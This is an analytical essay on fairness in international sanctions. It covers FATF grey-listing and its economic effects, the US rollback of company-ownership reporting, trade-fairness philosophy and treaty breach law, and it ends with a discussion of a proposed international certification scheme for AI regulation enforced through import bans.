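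FATF does not ask firms to apply special checks to customers merely because they have links to a grey-listed country, but national regulators may still want firms to consider those links. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026), for example, encourages firms to take the grey list into account when they assess the risk of a customer or transaction.

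Suppose a carpet maker in Nepal, which is on the grey list, sells to a German buyer for dollars. Its bank in Kathmandu relies on a correspondent bank, a foreign bank that handles payments on its behalf. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that many banks sort countries by risk using software, which they typically update when FATF publishes its list. The software may now hold the carpet payment for an employee to check, which delays the payment and raises its cost. The correspondent may also decide that its business with Nepal is no longer profitable and close the Kathmandu bank's account.

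Banks have good reason to be cautious, because the fees from a small country's payments could hardly justify the risk of a large penalty. TD Bank paid about $3.1 billion in American penalties after it processed more than $400 million for a laundering network without promptly reporting the suspicious activity, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026).

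FATF has no power to punish commercial activity, as Lawfare notes in a review of a book by the political scientist Julia Morse. Morse argues that FATF came to rely on banks for enforcement. This also suits the United States, which avoids some of the political consequences of issuing its own blacklist.

### How much capital do listed countries lose?

Countries with weak financial supervision often have other problems that drive investors away, so a fall in investment after a listing does not prove that the listing caused it. Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to isolate the effect of listing in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. Their main estimate used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 countries, mostly emerging or developing economies. FATF had grey-listed 28 of them.

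They began with 2,842 candidate variables, such as American interest rates, credit ratings and combinations of these. They used lasso, a statistical method that discards variables with little predictive value, once to find what predicted capital inflows and again to find what predicted a listing. They then estimated the effect of listing while holding constant every variable that either search had selected. Running two searches reduces the risk of omitting a variable that predicts listing strongly but inflows only weakly. The method cannot correct for a cause that none of the 2,842 variables captured.

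Capital inflows were 7.6 percent of GDP lower around a listing, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.6 to 10.5 percent. In separate estimates, foreign direct investment fell by 3.0 percent of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9 percent, and other inflows, such as bank loans and trade credit, by 3.6 percent. For a country that produces $10 billion a quarter, 7.6 percent of GDP is $760 million a quarter.

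The loss was temporary, and a simpler analysis in the same paper showed inflows recovering after the initial drop. The estimate covers the period from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it, and it changed with the period chosen. It was 4.8 percent with one quarter on each side of the announcement and 8.2 percent with four. Listings made up about 0.7 percent of the observations, so a few unusual cases could have strongly affected the result.

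Lagarda and Verastegui found a much smaller effect. Using data on 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed at some point, they estimated that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million for the same country. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the date of publication. The timing suggests that the listing itself matters, since FATF's criticisms had often been known for months.

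Other studies are harder to reconcile. Kida and Paetzold report that Kudrle found little systematic effect on 38 tax havens, while Collin, Cook and Soramaki found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments. Morse found that bank inflows fell by about 15 percent, but her sample included only ten listed countries. When other researchers extended her analysis to 47 listed countries, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They pointed out that banks can buy risk profiles of individual clients, which are more informative than a list of countries.

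The evidence suggests that the average listed country suffers some loss, probably closer to the 2026 estimate than to the IMF paper's. Governments may act because they expect a large loss, even if the actual loss is small. None of these estimates measures whether listing reduces money laundering, and some payments may move to informal channels that officials cannot see.

### How Monaco left the grey list

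European evaluators completed a critical report on Monaco in December 2022, and FATF put the country on the grey list in June 2024. Monaco agreed to a plan that required it to seize more suspected criminal property at home, ask foreign authorities more often to seize criminal assets, and punish breaches of its rules on company ownership more firmly.

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), published in June, still listed Monaco. On 30 October 2026 FATF removed Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of Congo from the list. According to National Law Review, all four had completed their plans, and inspectors had visited each country to check. The Congolese case shows that a very poor country can also finish the process.

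FATF listing satisfies the release condition better than the American forced-labour tariffs do. Monaco knew what it had to do, and FATF removed it from the list once inspectors confirmed that it had done so. Cambodia enacted the import ban it had promised and still faced the same tariff.

Lagarda and Verastegui estimate, however, that only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows return after a country is removed from the list, probably because banks that have closed correspondent accounts are slow to reopen them. FATF cannot order them to do so. National Law Review advises American banks to reassess the four countries but not to relax their controls automatically.

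A country that makes too little progress can face further action. FATF has told Vietnam that it expects tangible improvements by February 2027 and will otherwise consider its next steps.

### Which countries are on the list?

After the October removals, 18 names remained on the grey list: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, the British Virgin Islands and Yemen. Most are poor, and several have recently been at war. Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands are the clearest exceptions. None of the G7 countries that helped create FATF is on the list.

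Afronomicslaw, a website on international economic law and Africa, objects that FATF has never listed Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg or Japan. It counts them among the main suppliers of financial secrecy and says this secrecy helps people move illicit money out of Africa. An African country can therefore lose investment because its controls are weak, while the places where its stolen money ends up face no such loss.

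The pattern alone does not prove bias, because poor countries often have too few trained investigators and bank supervisors. A better test is whether FATF treats powerful and weaker countries the same way when they have the same fault. The American record on company ownership comes close to such a test.

### The United States and company ownership

Criminals often use shell companies, which have no real business, to hide who controls their money. Under Recommendation 24, governments should therefore ensure that officials can identify a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. In *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016), FATF praised the American system as a whole but found "serious gaps" in access to this information and rated the United States non-compliant with the recommendation.

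In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required millions of companies to report their owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In March 2024 FATF raised the U.S. rating for beneficial ownership reporting two levels, to largely compliant. FATF cited the Act's implementation, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. receives upgraded rating for beneficial ownership information reporting* (2024). It also relied on a rule that made banks collect ownership information from companies opening accounts, according to JD Supra.

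A year later the United States abandoned most of the reform. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners, as Mondaq's *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed* (2026) recounts. Foreign companies registered to do business there must still report their owners, but only the foreign ones. A final rule made these exemptions permanent in August 2026, and FinCEN said it would delete the information it held on Americans, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for US Companies* (2026).

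The US also loosened its rule for banks. They must still identify a company's owners, but since February 2026 generally only when the company opens its first account, rather than every time it opens one (National Law Review, *FinCEN Relaxes the Requirements to Identify the Beneficial Owners*, 2026). This mostly removes repeated checks. The loss of the ownership reports is more serious, and the US Government Accountability Office warned in June that it may perpetuate the risk of illicit finance (Jarvis, *GAO Flags Risks After Corporate Transparency Act Rollback*, 2026).

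The United States fails the condition of own compliance on this point, because it demands from foreign companies information that it no longer demands from its own. It also still judges other countries. American officials took part in the June 2026 plenary that adopted the evaluations of Canada and Türkiye (U.S. Treasury Department, *READOUT*, 2026). The same plenary added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to the grey list (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2026).

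### The same method for strong and weak members

FATF published its latest evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. According to ABC Color, the country got high or substantial ratings on nine of the 11 outcomes and fully or largely met 30 of the 40 recommendations. The latter total was 32 in 2024, but FATF has since revised its method. The evaluators criticised the exemption of American companies from ownership reporting and the exclusion of lawyers, accountants and estate agents from comprehensive money-laundering rules. The gap in ownership reporting is large, since Americans filed more than 5 million applications to form companies in 2025, according to the Turkish news report *FATF, ABD'yi artırılmış izlemeye aldı; kurumsal şeffaflıkta eksiklikler sürüyor*.

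FATF placed the United States under enhanced follow-up, which means closer reporting to FATF, and gave it a three-year roadmap for correcting the main deficiencies. Enhanced follow-up is different from the grey list, which FATF calls "increased monitoring".

FATF's defenders can reply that it judges members and non-members by the same method. Its plenary adopted evaluations of Austria, Italy and Singapore, all members, in February 2026 (FATF 2026). A listing also depends on more than one weak law, and the United States does well in other areas. From 2021 to 2025 it convicted 6,441 people of money laundering and recovered more than $18 billion in criminal assets. Canada was also only partially compliant on company ownership, and it earned six substantial ratings and no high ones. Yet The Legal 500 reports that Canada was placed in regular follow-up, which is less demanding than the American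 result. FATF has also listed members, including Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023.

This is a good defence of the ratings, because a country that catches many launderers despite a bad ownership law may well be less dangerous than one with a good law and no prosecutions. Similarly, a country could protect turtles without the American fishing gear. But the defence does not show that FATF would list the United States if its results were poor. Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* raised that question before the evaluation, and it remains unanswered because the United States received good marks.

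Even the same listing would affect countries differently. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. A correspondent bank can stop serving Nepal and lose little business, but a large international bank can hardly stop dealing in dollars. The three-year roadmap therefore puts less pressure on the United States than the grey list puts on Nepal, even though both countries have been told to correct their laws.

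## Whether a policy open to every state can be unfair

Any government could have subsidised jets, left court orders unenforced or let companies hide their owners. A government that faces a sanction for one of these policies may reply that the same advantage was open to every other state. If this reply is sound, subsidies and lax standards do not wrong anyone unless they break a promise.

### The argument from universal availability

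The argument has three steps. Every state may adopt the policy under the same rules. A state that declines does so because it prefers something else, such as clean rivers or lower taxes. And a state cannot fairly complain about a disadvantage it accepted to get something it valued more.

Christensen gives a version of this reply in *Fair Trade, Formal Equality, and Preferential Treatment*. Suppose country A has strict environmental law, country B has lax law, and A's firms call the difference unfair. If they object only to the difference, B can answer that A could remove it by relaxing its own law. A presumably keeps its strict law because it gives A's people a healthier environment. B may earn more from trade, but it gives up environmental quality to do so and may not be better off overall.

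If state A objects that state B's law is unjust in itself, B cannot defend the law by replying that every state could adopt it. For example, if B permits forced labour, A could match that policy only by committing the same injustice.

The opposite argument is that when every state can adopt a policy, each has reason to fear that the others will, and may adopt it solely out of that fear. All of them may then end up worse off than if none had adopted it, so they need a common rule.

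Each argument is right about some policies. The three invented examples below show what determines whether a policy open to every state is unfair. In every table, the first figure is for country A and the second is for country B.

### A subsidy race

Two countries each have an aircraft maker, and both makers want an airline's order that would bring a profit of $100 million. Without subsidies, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected profit is $50 million. Either government can offer its maker a $40 million subsidy, payable only if it wins the order, which the maker would pass on to the airline as a lower price. If only one government offers the subsidy, its maker wins. If both do, the chances are even again.

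| Expected gain, $ million | B does not subsidise | B subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| A does not subsidise | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| A subsidises | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

A gains by subsidising whatever B does. It expects 60 instead of 50 if B does not subsidise, and 30 instead of 0 if B does. B faces the same choice, so both subsidise and each expects 30, although each would expect 50 if neither subsidised. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The second step of the availability argument fails here because neither country's choice shows which outcome it prefers: both would rather that neither subsidised, but neither can bring that about alone.

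As in the dispute between Brazil and Canada, the buyer benefits. Whenever one or both countries subsidise, the two together lose $40 million, which the airline gains.

### Standards that should differ

A rich country, A, and a poor country, B, each decide whether to require filters on factory chimneys. The smoke does not cross the border. Filters cost $50 per resident a year in both countries. People in A would pay up to $80 a year for the cleaner air, but people in B would pay only $20, because they need the money for food and medicine.

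| Net benefit per resident, $ a year | B requires no filters | B requires filters |
|---|---|---|
| A requires no filters | 0, 0 | 0, −30 |
| A requires filters | 30, 0 | 30, −30 |

Each country does best if A requires filters and B does not. A common strict standard would cost each resident of B $30, and a common lax one would cost each resident of A the same amount. Two equally rich countries could also differ in this way if people in one cared more about clean air.

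The availability argument works well here. But the table leaves out trade, and A's factories may lose customers to B's. Christensen replies that A's consumers gain from cheaper imports, and that A's government could use some of that gain to compensate workers who lose their jobs. He concedes that compensation often meets political resistance. Compensation may also fail to satisfy the workers. *Fair Trade Agreements* (Passarelli and Staiger, 2024) cites research suggesting that people may prefer keeping a job to losing it and receiving money.

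A more serious weakness is that the argument depends on the $20 figure reflecting what people in B want. If a government jails people for protesting against smoke, other people's silence is not evidence that they do not mind it.

### A shared hazard

Two neighbouring countries each have a laboratory that studies a dangerous virus. Safe containment costs $2 billion. A laboratory without it will eventually leak, and the epidemic will cost each country $10 billion. A leak from the second laboratory would add no further cost, because the virus would already have spread.

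| Cost, $ billion | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 2, 2 | 12, 10 |
| A is lax | 10, 12 | 10, 10 |

If B is lax, A suffers the epidemic whatever it does. By becoming lax too, A saves only the $2 billion it would have spent on containment, which is a fifth of the $10 billion that B's laxity cost it. In the subsidy race, by contrast, a country that matched its rival recovered $30 million of a $50 million loss. The availability argument is therefore weakest here, because being free to be lax gives A little protection from a lax neighbour.

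A country that drops containment while its neighbour keeps it raises its own costs from $2 billion to $10 billion, so each country wants to keep containment as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Inspections that build this trust may therefore do more good than threats. Threats become more relevant if a government underestimates the risk.

### Permission and ability

Countries allowed the same subsidies may not be equally able to provide them, as Brazil's costly bonds showed. Suppose lenders in the jet example charge B so much that it must spend $70 million to give the airline a $40 million discount.

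B would no longer start a subsidy race, because subsidising alone would leave it with $30 million instead of $50 million. A would still start one, and B's best response would be to subsidise as well and expect $15 million. If the discount cost B more than $100 million, B would not subsidise, and A would win every order and earn $60 million on each. A would then be better off without a ban. So a government with a rich treasury can have a selfish reason to defend every country's freedom to subsidise.

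Countries also differ in their ability to comply. Christensen explains that WTO rules often place a greater burden on poor countries, which have weaker safety nets for workers who lose their jobs to imports, need more administrative reform, and must spend money on compliance that could have gone to development.

In the virus example, suppose containment would cost B $12 billion because it must first build a reliable power supply. B would stay lax even if A were strict, because an epidemic would cost it only $10 billion. A could offer B $3 billion towards containment. A would then pay $5 billion in all and B $9 billion, instead of losing $10 billion each. A sanction that cost B more than $2 billion would also persuade it, and would cost A less. But B would then pay the full $12 billion for containment, which is $2 billion more than it would lose in an epidemic without sanctions.

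A uniform rule is sometimes a mistake. Christensen argues that rich countries have subsidised farming so heavily that they produce too much, while poor countries support it too little and produce too little. Cutting subsidies may be sensible for rich countries and disastrous for poor ones. He defends special treatment for poor countries on three possible grounds: a duty to relieve poverty, compensation for past harms such as colonialism, and a fairer division of the burdens of trade. All three depend on whether the special treatment helps those countries.

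### Philosophers and economists on unfair trade

People often describe fair trade as a level playing field. Risse (2005) points out in *Fairness in Trade* that this description is puzzling, because trade thrives on differences between countries. Philosophers and economists have offered several accounts of when such a difference becomes unfair.

According to the pauper-labour argument, an industry deserves help when it must compete with goods that are cheap because of oppression or lower social standards abroad. Risse (2007), in *Fairness in trade I*, accepts this argument, though many economists dismiss it in undergraduate classes. Passarelli and Staiger explain that, under what Risse calls the "Moderate Westphalian View", the industry's claim is against its own government. Oppressed workers abroad also have a claim against a country that trades with theirs. The availability argument does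 not answer the industry's claim, because it defends only the foreign government. A Turkish carmaker could ask its own government for help even if the exporting country had every right to its laws.

Christensen doubts that low labour standards are always unjust. A poor country's government may reasonably believe that badly paid factory jobs reduce poverty better than any morally acceptable alternative, or that other countries' injustice has closed off the better alternatives. This is a good argument against punishing that government, but it is less clearly an argument against helping workers in other countries who lose their jobs. *Risse on Justice in Trade*, a 2014 commentary in the journal Ethics & International Affairs, makes the opposite criticism, calling Risse's account minimalist and arguing that other moderate positions better capture people's legitimate concerns about trade.

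Kurjanska and Risse (2008), in *Fairness in trade II*, examine two defences of farm subsidies. Farmers may claim that their fellow citizens owe them support, or a country may want to pay for something it values, such as cheese from French cows. Hassoun (2011), in *Making Free Trade Fair*, explains why Kurjanska and Risse reject both. Citizens are entitled to general support in hard times but not to a particular occupation, and relieving poverty abroad matters more than preserving a country's food culture. Kurjanska and Risse therefore think the WTO is right to reject export subsidies while accepting some other support for producers. On their account, the harm a subsidy does to poor people seems to matter more than whether every government can pay one.

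Hassoun objects that Kurjanska and Risse have not shown free trade to be the best way to help the poor. Some subsidies might help more, and, as they acknowledge, freer farm trade could raise prices for poor countries that import food. Their argument also fits the dispute over jets poorly, because the customers there were airlines in the United States and Spain.

The philosopher Aaron James treats trade as a shared practice whose purpose is to raise every participating country's national income. According to Hassoun's *Fair Trade Under Fire*, James concludes that countries should share the gains equally and that trade should leave nobody worse off than if their country did not trade. On this view, rules that gave every country an equal right to subsidise would still be unfair if rich countries captured most of the gains.

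Hassoun replies that identifying what would justify a practice does not show that the practice should exist. Even if a good dictator would rule through fear, that does not justify dictatorship. Trade might also have a better purpose than raising national incomes, such as helping the world's poorest people as much as possible.

*On Trade Justice, Power and Institutions* (Suttle 2021) focuses on how each state's own laws affect outsiders. After Britain left the European Union, EU import rules hurt Scottish fishers, although no international agreement required or prohibited those rules. Suttle thinks a state must be able to justify such laws to the outsiders they affect. Telling the fishers that Britain could impose the same rules on French fish would be a poor justification.

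It is hard to decide which effects need justifying, because almost any law has some effect abroad. The EU's rules directly control what the fishers may sell in the EU, whereas a lax labour law in a third country affects them only by making a competitor's fish cheaper. If every such effect needed justifying, governments would have to answer to foreigners for most of their domestic policy.

The economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger give governments more freedom to set their own standards. When a large country raises a tariff, foreign exporters may cut their prices to keep selling there, and so bear part of the cost. Bagwell and Staiger argue that trade agreements exist to stop governments from shifting costs onto one another in this way. In their view, governments can otherwise choose their own standards, as long as they do not take back market access they have promised. If a country promised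 a low steel tariff and then relaxed pollution rules for its own mills, imports could fall much as if it had raised the tariff, and its trading partners would have a fair complaint.

This approach explains the chimney example well but not the ban on export subsidies, because importing countries benefit from the lower prices. Passarelli and Staiger point out that the approach also fails if people object to another country's policy itself, such as allowing dangerous working conditions, and not just to the competition it causes. Governments would then have to negotiate over working conditions as well as tariffs.

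Passarelli and Staiger let each citizen decide what counts as unfair. This helps predict which agreements governments will want but cannot show whether a complaint is justified. They cite evidence that people want more protection after a trade shock if the imports come from a developing country. If popular resentment were enough to justify a complaint, poor countries could face harsher sanctions than rich ones for the same conduct.

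### A sanctioning state that breaks its own standard

A state that breaks the standard it enforces may be acting unjustly, hypocritically or merely unconvincingly, depending largely on its complaint.

Suppose again that Türkiye puts a tariff on cars from countries that allow long factory shifts, although its own plants run them. If the complaint is about price, it fails because Turkish carmakers already have the advantage they object to. The tariff then gives them protection they have no claim to and unfairly takes sales from foreign carmakers.

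If the complaint is about cross-border harm, Türkiye's own conduct weakens it but does not defeat it. A country that pollutes a shared river still suffers from its neighbour's waste, so it can fairly ask the neighbour to do some of the cleanup, but not all of it.

Hypocrisy matters least to whether a moral complaint is justified. Someone forced to pick cotton has the same claim to freedom, and a ban on the cotton might help to free them, even if the country imposing the ban exploits its own prisoners. That country has lost its standing to condemn others, but its hypocrisy does not excuse the people who use forced labour.

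Christensen quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who observed that an argument "changes its aspect" when the person making it helps to make its premises true. Some people argue that poor countries should give up special treatment because rich countries respond to it by keeping high barriers against textiles and farm goods. An independent economist could offer that advice honestly, but a rich country's government could not, because it chooses to keep the barriers. Similarly, a government that shuts out a poor country's crops is badly placed to condemn the sweatshops where its farmers then look for work.

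However, a sanction costs the target money as well as condemning it. The target can reasonably ask why it should pay when the sanctioning state does not. For a grave wrong such as forced labour, it is usually better to enforce the rule against both states, but if that is impossible, one-sided enforcement may still be better than none. One-sided enforcement of a rule about competition is much harder to defend, because it distorts competition itself.

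A sanctioning state's conduct also affects whether others believe its reasons. In *The Meaning of "Unfair" in United States Import Policy*, Finger (1992) studied 774 American subsidy and dumping cases from 1980 to 1988. Dumping broadly means selling abroad for less than at home or below cost. Officials cleared the exporter in only 11 percent of their decisions on whether foreign goods were subsidised or dumped. Of the cases that ended without action, more than six in seven did so because no American producer had been harmed. Finger concluded that injury to American producers and domestic politics decided the outcome, and that "unfair" was a label officials added.

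Finger compared an industry seeking protection with the owner of a broken car. The owner needs the mechanic to find the real fault, but the industry gains whenever the government makes its foreign rivals raise their prices, whether or not those rivals were unfair. Industries therefore want the broadest possible definition of unfairness. Finger also found that countries that could retaliate got negotiated settlements more often than those that could not. His data are old, but a government that expects its treatment to depend on its ability to retaliate has less reason to reform, because it doubts that reform would end the sanction.

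### When one breach excuses another

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers cases where one state claims that another broke the rule first. The convention took effect in 1980 and has 116 parties, according to the United Nations. The United States is not a party, but it accepts much of the convention as customary law.

Article 60 applies only to a material breach, which means rejecting the treaty outright or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has two parties, the innocent one may end or suspend it. If it has more, there are three possibilities:

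- The other parties may unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty, either with the offender alone or among all of them.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any innocent party may suspend its own performance altogether if the breach "radically changes the position of every party".

A state that wants to use these rights must normally notify the others and wait three months. The treaty may also set its own procedure. Article 60 does not let states suspend provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people, an exception that Switzerland proposed in 1969.

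Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British lawyer who worked on the law of treaties for the United Nations in the 1950s, divided treaty obligations into three kinds, and his division helps to explain these rules. One kind, reciprocal obligations, consists of exchanges between pairs of states. If states A and B exempt each other's diplomats from tax and B starts taxing A's, A can respond in kind without affecting any other state.

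Interdependent obligations are duties that each party keeps only because all the others do, as in disarmament. A country that has given up its missiles is in danger if even one rival keeps them, so a serious breach by one party can release everyone. Some treaties follow the same logic in setting when they take effect. The treaty banning nuclear tests cannot take effect until all 44 countries on a list have ratified it, as *Nuclear Powers' Disarmament Obligation* (2013) explains.

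Integral obligations bind each state whatever the others do. A government may not start torturing prisoners just because another government has. Much of labour law and human rights law works this way, which is another reason that accusing the complaining state of hypocrisy is a weak defence against a complaint about forced labour.

Canada bypassed the WTO's procedure for retaliation when it matched Brazil's export subsidy. Without that procedure, Brazil's breach might have released Canada from its duty towards Brazil, because the ban on export subsidies looks mostly reciprocal.

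The duty to contain the virus is interdependent in the example, because containment is useless to A if B is lax. Most real hazards are less extreme. If fifty countries had laboratories and one became lax, the other forty-nine would still reduce the danger by staying strict. Releasing the forty-nine from their duty could turn one likely leak into fifty. A treaty on such a hazard therefore needs to define carefully which breaches release the other parties, and to provide lesser responses for smaller breaches.

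Lawyers disagree about whether a state can stop performing a treaty just because the other side has failed to perform, without meeting the conditions in Article 60. In 1995 Greece promised not to oppose its northern neighbour's membership of NATO if the neighbour applied under an agreed provisional name. Greece later opposed it and argued that the neighbour's own failure to perform justified doing so. In 2011 the International Court of Justice ruled against Greece without deciding whether this defence exists. Simma (2011), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Simma*, thought the Court should have answered with "an unqualified 'no'". He considered Article 60 the only right under treaty law to suspend performance because of a breach. A countermeasure is a separate justification with its own conditions.

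If Simma is right, a state has few ways to excuse its own breach besides these two. Neither invalidates a complaint merely because the complainant has broken the same rule.

### The seven cases compared

The table applies the four reciprocity conditions to the seven cases. "Yes" means that the sanction, or the system behind it, meets the condition. Every case meets the equal availability condition at least roughly, so that condition does little to distinguish fair sanctions from unfair ones. Results on the other three vary much more. The table does not measure differences in whether countries can afford to comply, which are often the greater inequality.

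| Case | Equal availability | Own compliance | Like treatment | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft subsidies | Mostly: both could subsidise, but at different cost | No: both broke the ban | Mostly | Yes in law, but little remains to withdraw after delivery |
| 2020 proposal on environmental law | Yes | Not required | Doubtful: importing countries would judge | Doubtful: no defined threshold |
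| Labour law in Guatemala | Yes | Required by the agreement, but not tested | Yes in the agreement, unlike the later mechanism for Mexico | Not tested: no sanction followed |
| Shrimp and turtles | Yes | Yes | No at first, mostly yes after 1999 | Poor at first, yes after 1999 |
| EU carbon charge | Yes | Mostly | Mostly with verified data, less so with default values | Yes: the charge falls with emissions or a carbon price paid abroad |
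| Forced-labour tariffs | Yes | Partly: the US has an import ban but exempts its own prison labour | No | Doubtful: no clear way to remove the last 10 points |
| Money-laundering lists | Yes | No for the US on company ownership | Partly: same method, unequal effects | Yes, but not all the lost capital returns |

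## A proposal to bar goods made with AI from uncertified countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) lists countries with weak controls on money laundering and leaves banks to react. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar method for AI. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries whose AI regulation met a common minimum, and certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified countries.

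The proposal focuses on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety, and excludes systems that governments build for military or intelligence use. It is mainly a response to the risk that AI developed in one country will cause harm in another. Anyone with an internet connection can use a model trained abroad, and a person who designs a toxin with its help can release the toxin on another continent. Trager and colleagues also fear that governments will loosen their rules to help their own firms compete.

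### From a minimum standard to a trade ban

The IAIO would first write minimum standards with national regulators and AI firms. Trager and colleagues sketch one version with three licences: one for any model trained with more than, say, 10^24 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of computing), one for firms that train large models, and one for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Before training began, the developer would tell its regulator what data and hardware it planned to use. The developer or an outside tester would assess the dangers, and the regulator would control access to the finished model. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed developers and account for every advanced chip they bought.

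The threshold would need regular revision. If a better algorithm made training ten times as efficient, a developer could use 10^23 operations to build a model as capable as one that previously took 10^24, and avoid the licence.

Each government would then put the standards into its own law and run its own regulator. If a country could not afford a regulator, the IAIO would monitor its firms on request, but the government would still have to impose any penalties.

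Next, the IAIO would check whether each country's law matched the standards, whether officials could enforce it, and probably whether the system achieved defined results. This resembles civil aviation, where a United Nations agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines. The United States also makes its own assessments and can bar a country's airlines if its oversight falls short.

Certifying countries instead of firms helps protect commercial and military secrets. To judge whether a frontier model is safe, an inspector may need to see how the developer trained it, and governments would not want officials from a rival country to learn that. Under this scheme, only the developer's national regulator has to see it. But the IAIO would then rely most on national regulators in the countries with the most advanced developers, and those countries' governments may have the most to gain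 from leniency.

Finally, certified countries would block imports that relied on uncertified AI, and they could refuse to export advanced chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries. They could also agree not to undercut one another's restrictions, so that a buyer refused by one country could not buy from another. A country would need certification to buy the chips but might still be refused, since governments also restrict chip exports for other reasons.

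### Making enforcement a condition of certification

Import bans also hurt the countries that impose them, because their own buyers pay more or go without. Each country would therefore prefer to leave the bans to others, and if they all wait, no country will impose one. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, certification should require a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law. A country that kept buying from uncertified producers would then lose its own access to certified markets.

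Suppose ten certified countries must block goods from country X, which costs each of them $1 billion a year. Each also earns $8 billion a year from selling to the other nine. Without the rule, a country that ignores the ban saves $1 billion, and its open market makes little difference to X. With the rule, it still saves $1 billion but loses its $8 billion in sales. Enforcing the ban is then cheaper than ignoring it, so countries would no longer need to coordinate to enforce it and would have to coordinate to avoid it.

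The calculation changes if a large member leaves. Suppose that $5 billion of the $8 billion each of the others earns comes from sales to one country. Once that country is uncertified, the remaining nine must block its goods as well as X's, which raises the cost of enforcement to, say, $6 billion each. Certification now protects only $3 billion of each country's sales, so each of the nine would gain by leaving too. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that reduces the scheme to voluntary enforcement or ends it.

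The rule also moves part of the collective-action problem to the IAIO's board, which must vote to withdraw certification from a country that fails to enforce the standards. Members would hesitate to do so if that country were their largest customer. The proposal would give extra influence to the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for states with advanced nuclear technology. This may be necessary to persuade them to join, but it makes the board less likely to vote against one of them.

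Trager and colleagues say similar requirements have worked well in parts of maritime regulation. But shipping is a favourable case because a port can refuse entry to a ship.

### A hearing aid at the border

To see what customs officials would have to do, suppose a Malaysian company sells hearing aids to Canada. Both countries are certified, but country X is not. A model from X could have contributed to the product in four ways.

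| Use of AI from country X | What a Canadian customs officer could find |
|---|---|
| A developer in X trained the speech filter stored in the device | A software file with no reliable sign of its origin |
| The Malaysian company's programmers used a coding assistant from X | Ordinary software |
| A supplier used a model from X to design the battery | An ordinary battery |
| The hearing aid's phone app sends recordings to a model in X | Nothing, because the service does not pass through customs |

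It is unclear which of these uses the ban would cover. In one place, Trager and colleagues refer to goods whose supply chains "embody" uncertified AI, which plainly includes the speech filter but perhaps not the coding assistant. Elsewhere they refer to "any AI involved in product development", which includes the assistant and probably the battery design. They also describe products whose supply chains involve only certified countries. Read literally, that would exclude a model trained in Canada on chips from an uncertified country.

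Officials could not tell by examining the hearing aid whether it was made with AI from an uncertified country, so they would need records. Trager and colleagues describe how certified timber, which looks like any other timber, passes only between firms that hold certificates. Developers could similarly use existing techniques for marking digital files to attach a proof of origin to a model, and each firm that used the model could pass the proof on. The Malaysian company would then need records from its battery supplier and its programmers. If one programmer used X's assistant on a private account, the records would be wrong, and officials could not detect the error from the finished software.

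Canada would also have to decide whether to admit goods that lack records. If it did, exporters would have little reason to keep records. If it refused them, as the United States does with goods from Xinjiang, it would shut out small firms that had never used AI from X but could not prove it.

Knowing where a developer trained a model may not be enough either. Someone in X could take a model trained in Canada, remove its safeguards with further training and sell the result.

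The ban would be easier to enforce if it covered only products that contain a frontier model or give access to one, because few firms develop such models. But most of X's exports would then be unaffected, so X would have less reason to regulate.

To block the phone app, Canada would have to give orders to app stores, payment companies or internet providers. India banned several Chinese apps in 2020, and American officials considered banning TikTok. Such orders can work against a company that needs customers and payments, but they work much less well if the developer has published the model for anyone to download. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical products and expect that control systems will have to develop further.

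The import ban would protect Canadians mainly by giving X a reason to regulate. Even a perfect ban would not stop a person in X from using X's model to attack a computer in Canada.

### Exceptions for safety and morals

Trager and colleagues argue in an appendix that the trade restrictions they propose are, at first sight, compatible with trade law. In practice, a government would probably need to rely on one of that law's exceptions. Shang and Du, in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, explain that sanctions over a country's use of AI may breach the most-favoured-nation rule, national treatment and the general prohibition on import and export bans.

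The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers online services. Some of its obligations apply only to sectors that a member has promised to open, so if Canada had made no promise about AI services, it could exclude all foreign ones. It still could not ordinarily admit services from certified countries and exclude those from X, because the most-favoured-nation rule applies even without such a promise.

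Shang and Du suggest that harmful and harmless AI products might not be "like" products, since consumers may prefer one to the other. This reasoning could apply to a chatbot that spies on its users, but would hardly apply to two hearing aids that differ only in which coding assistant the programmers used.

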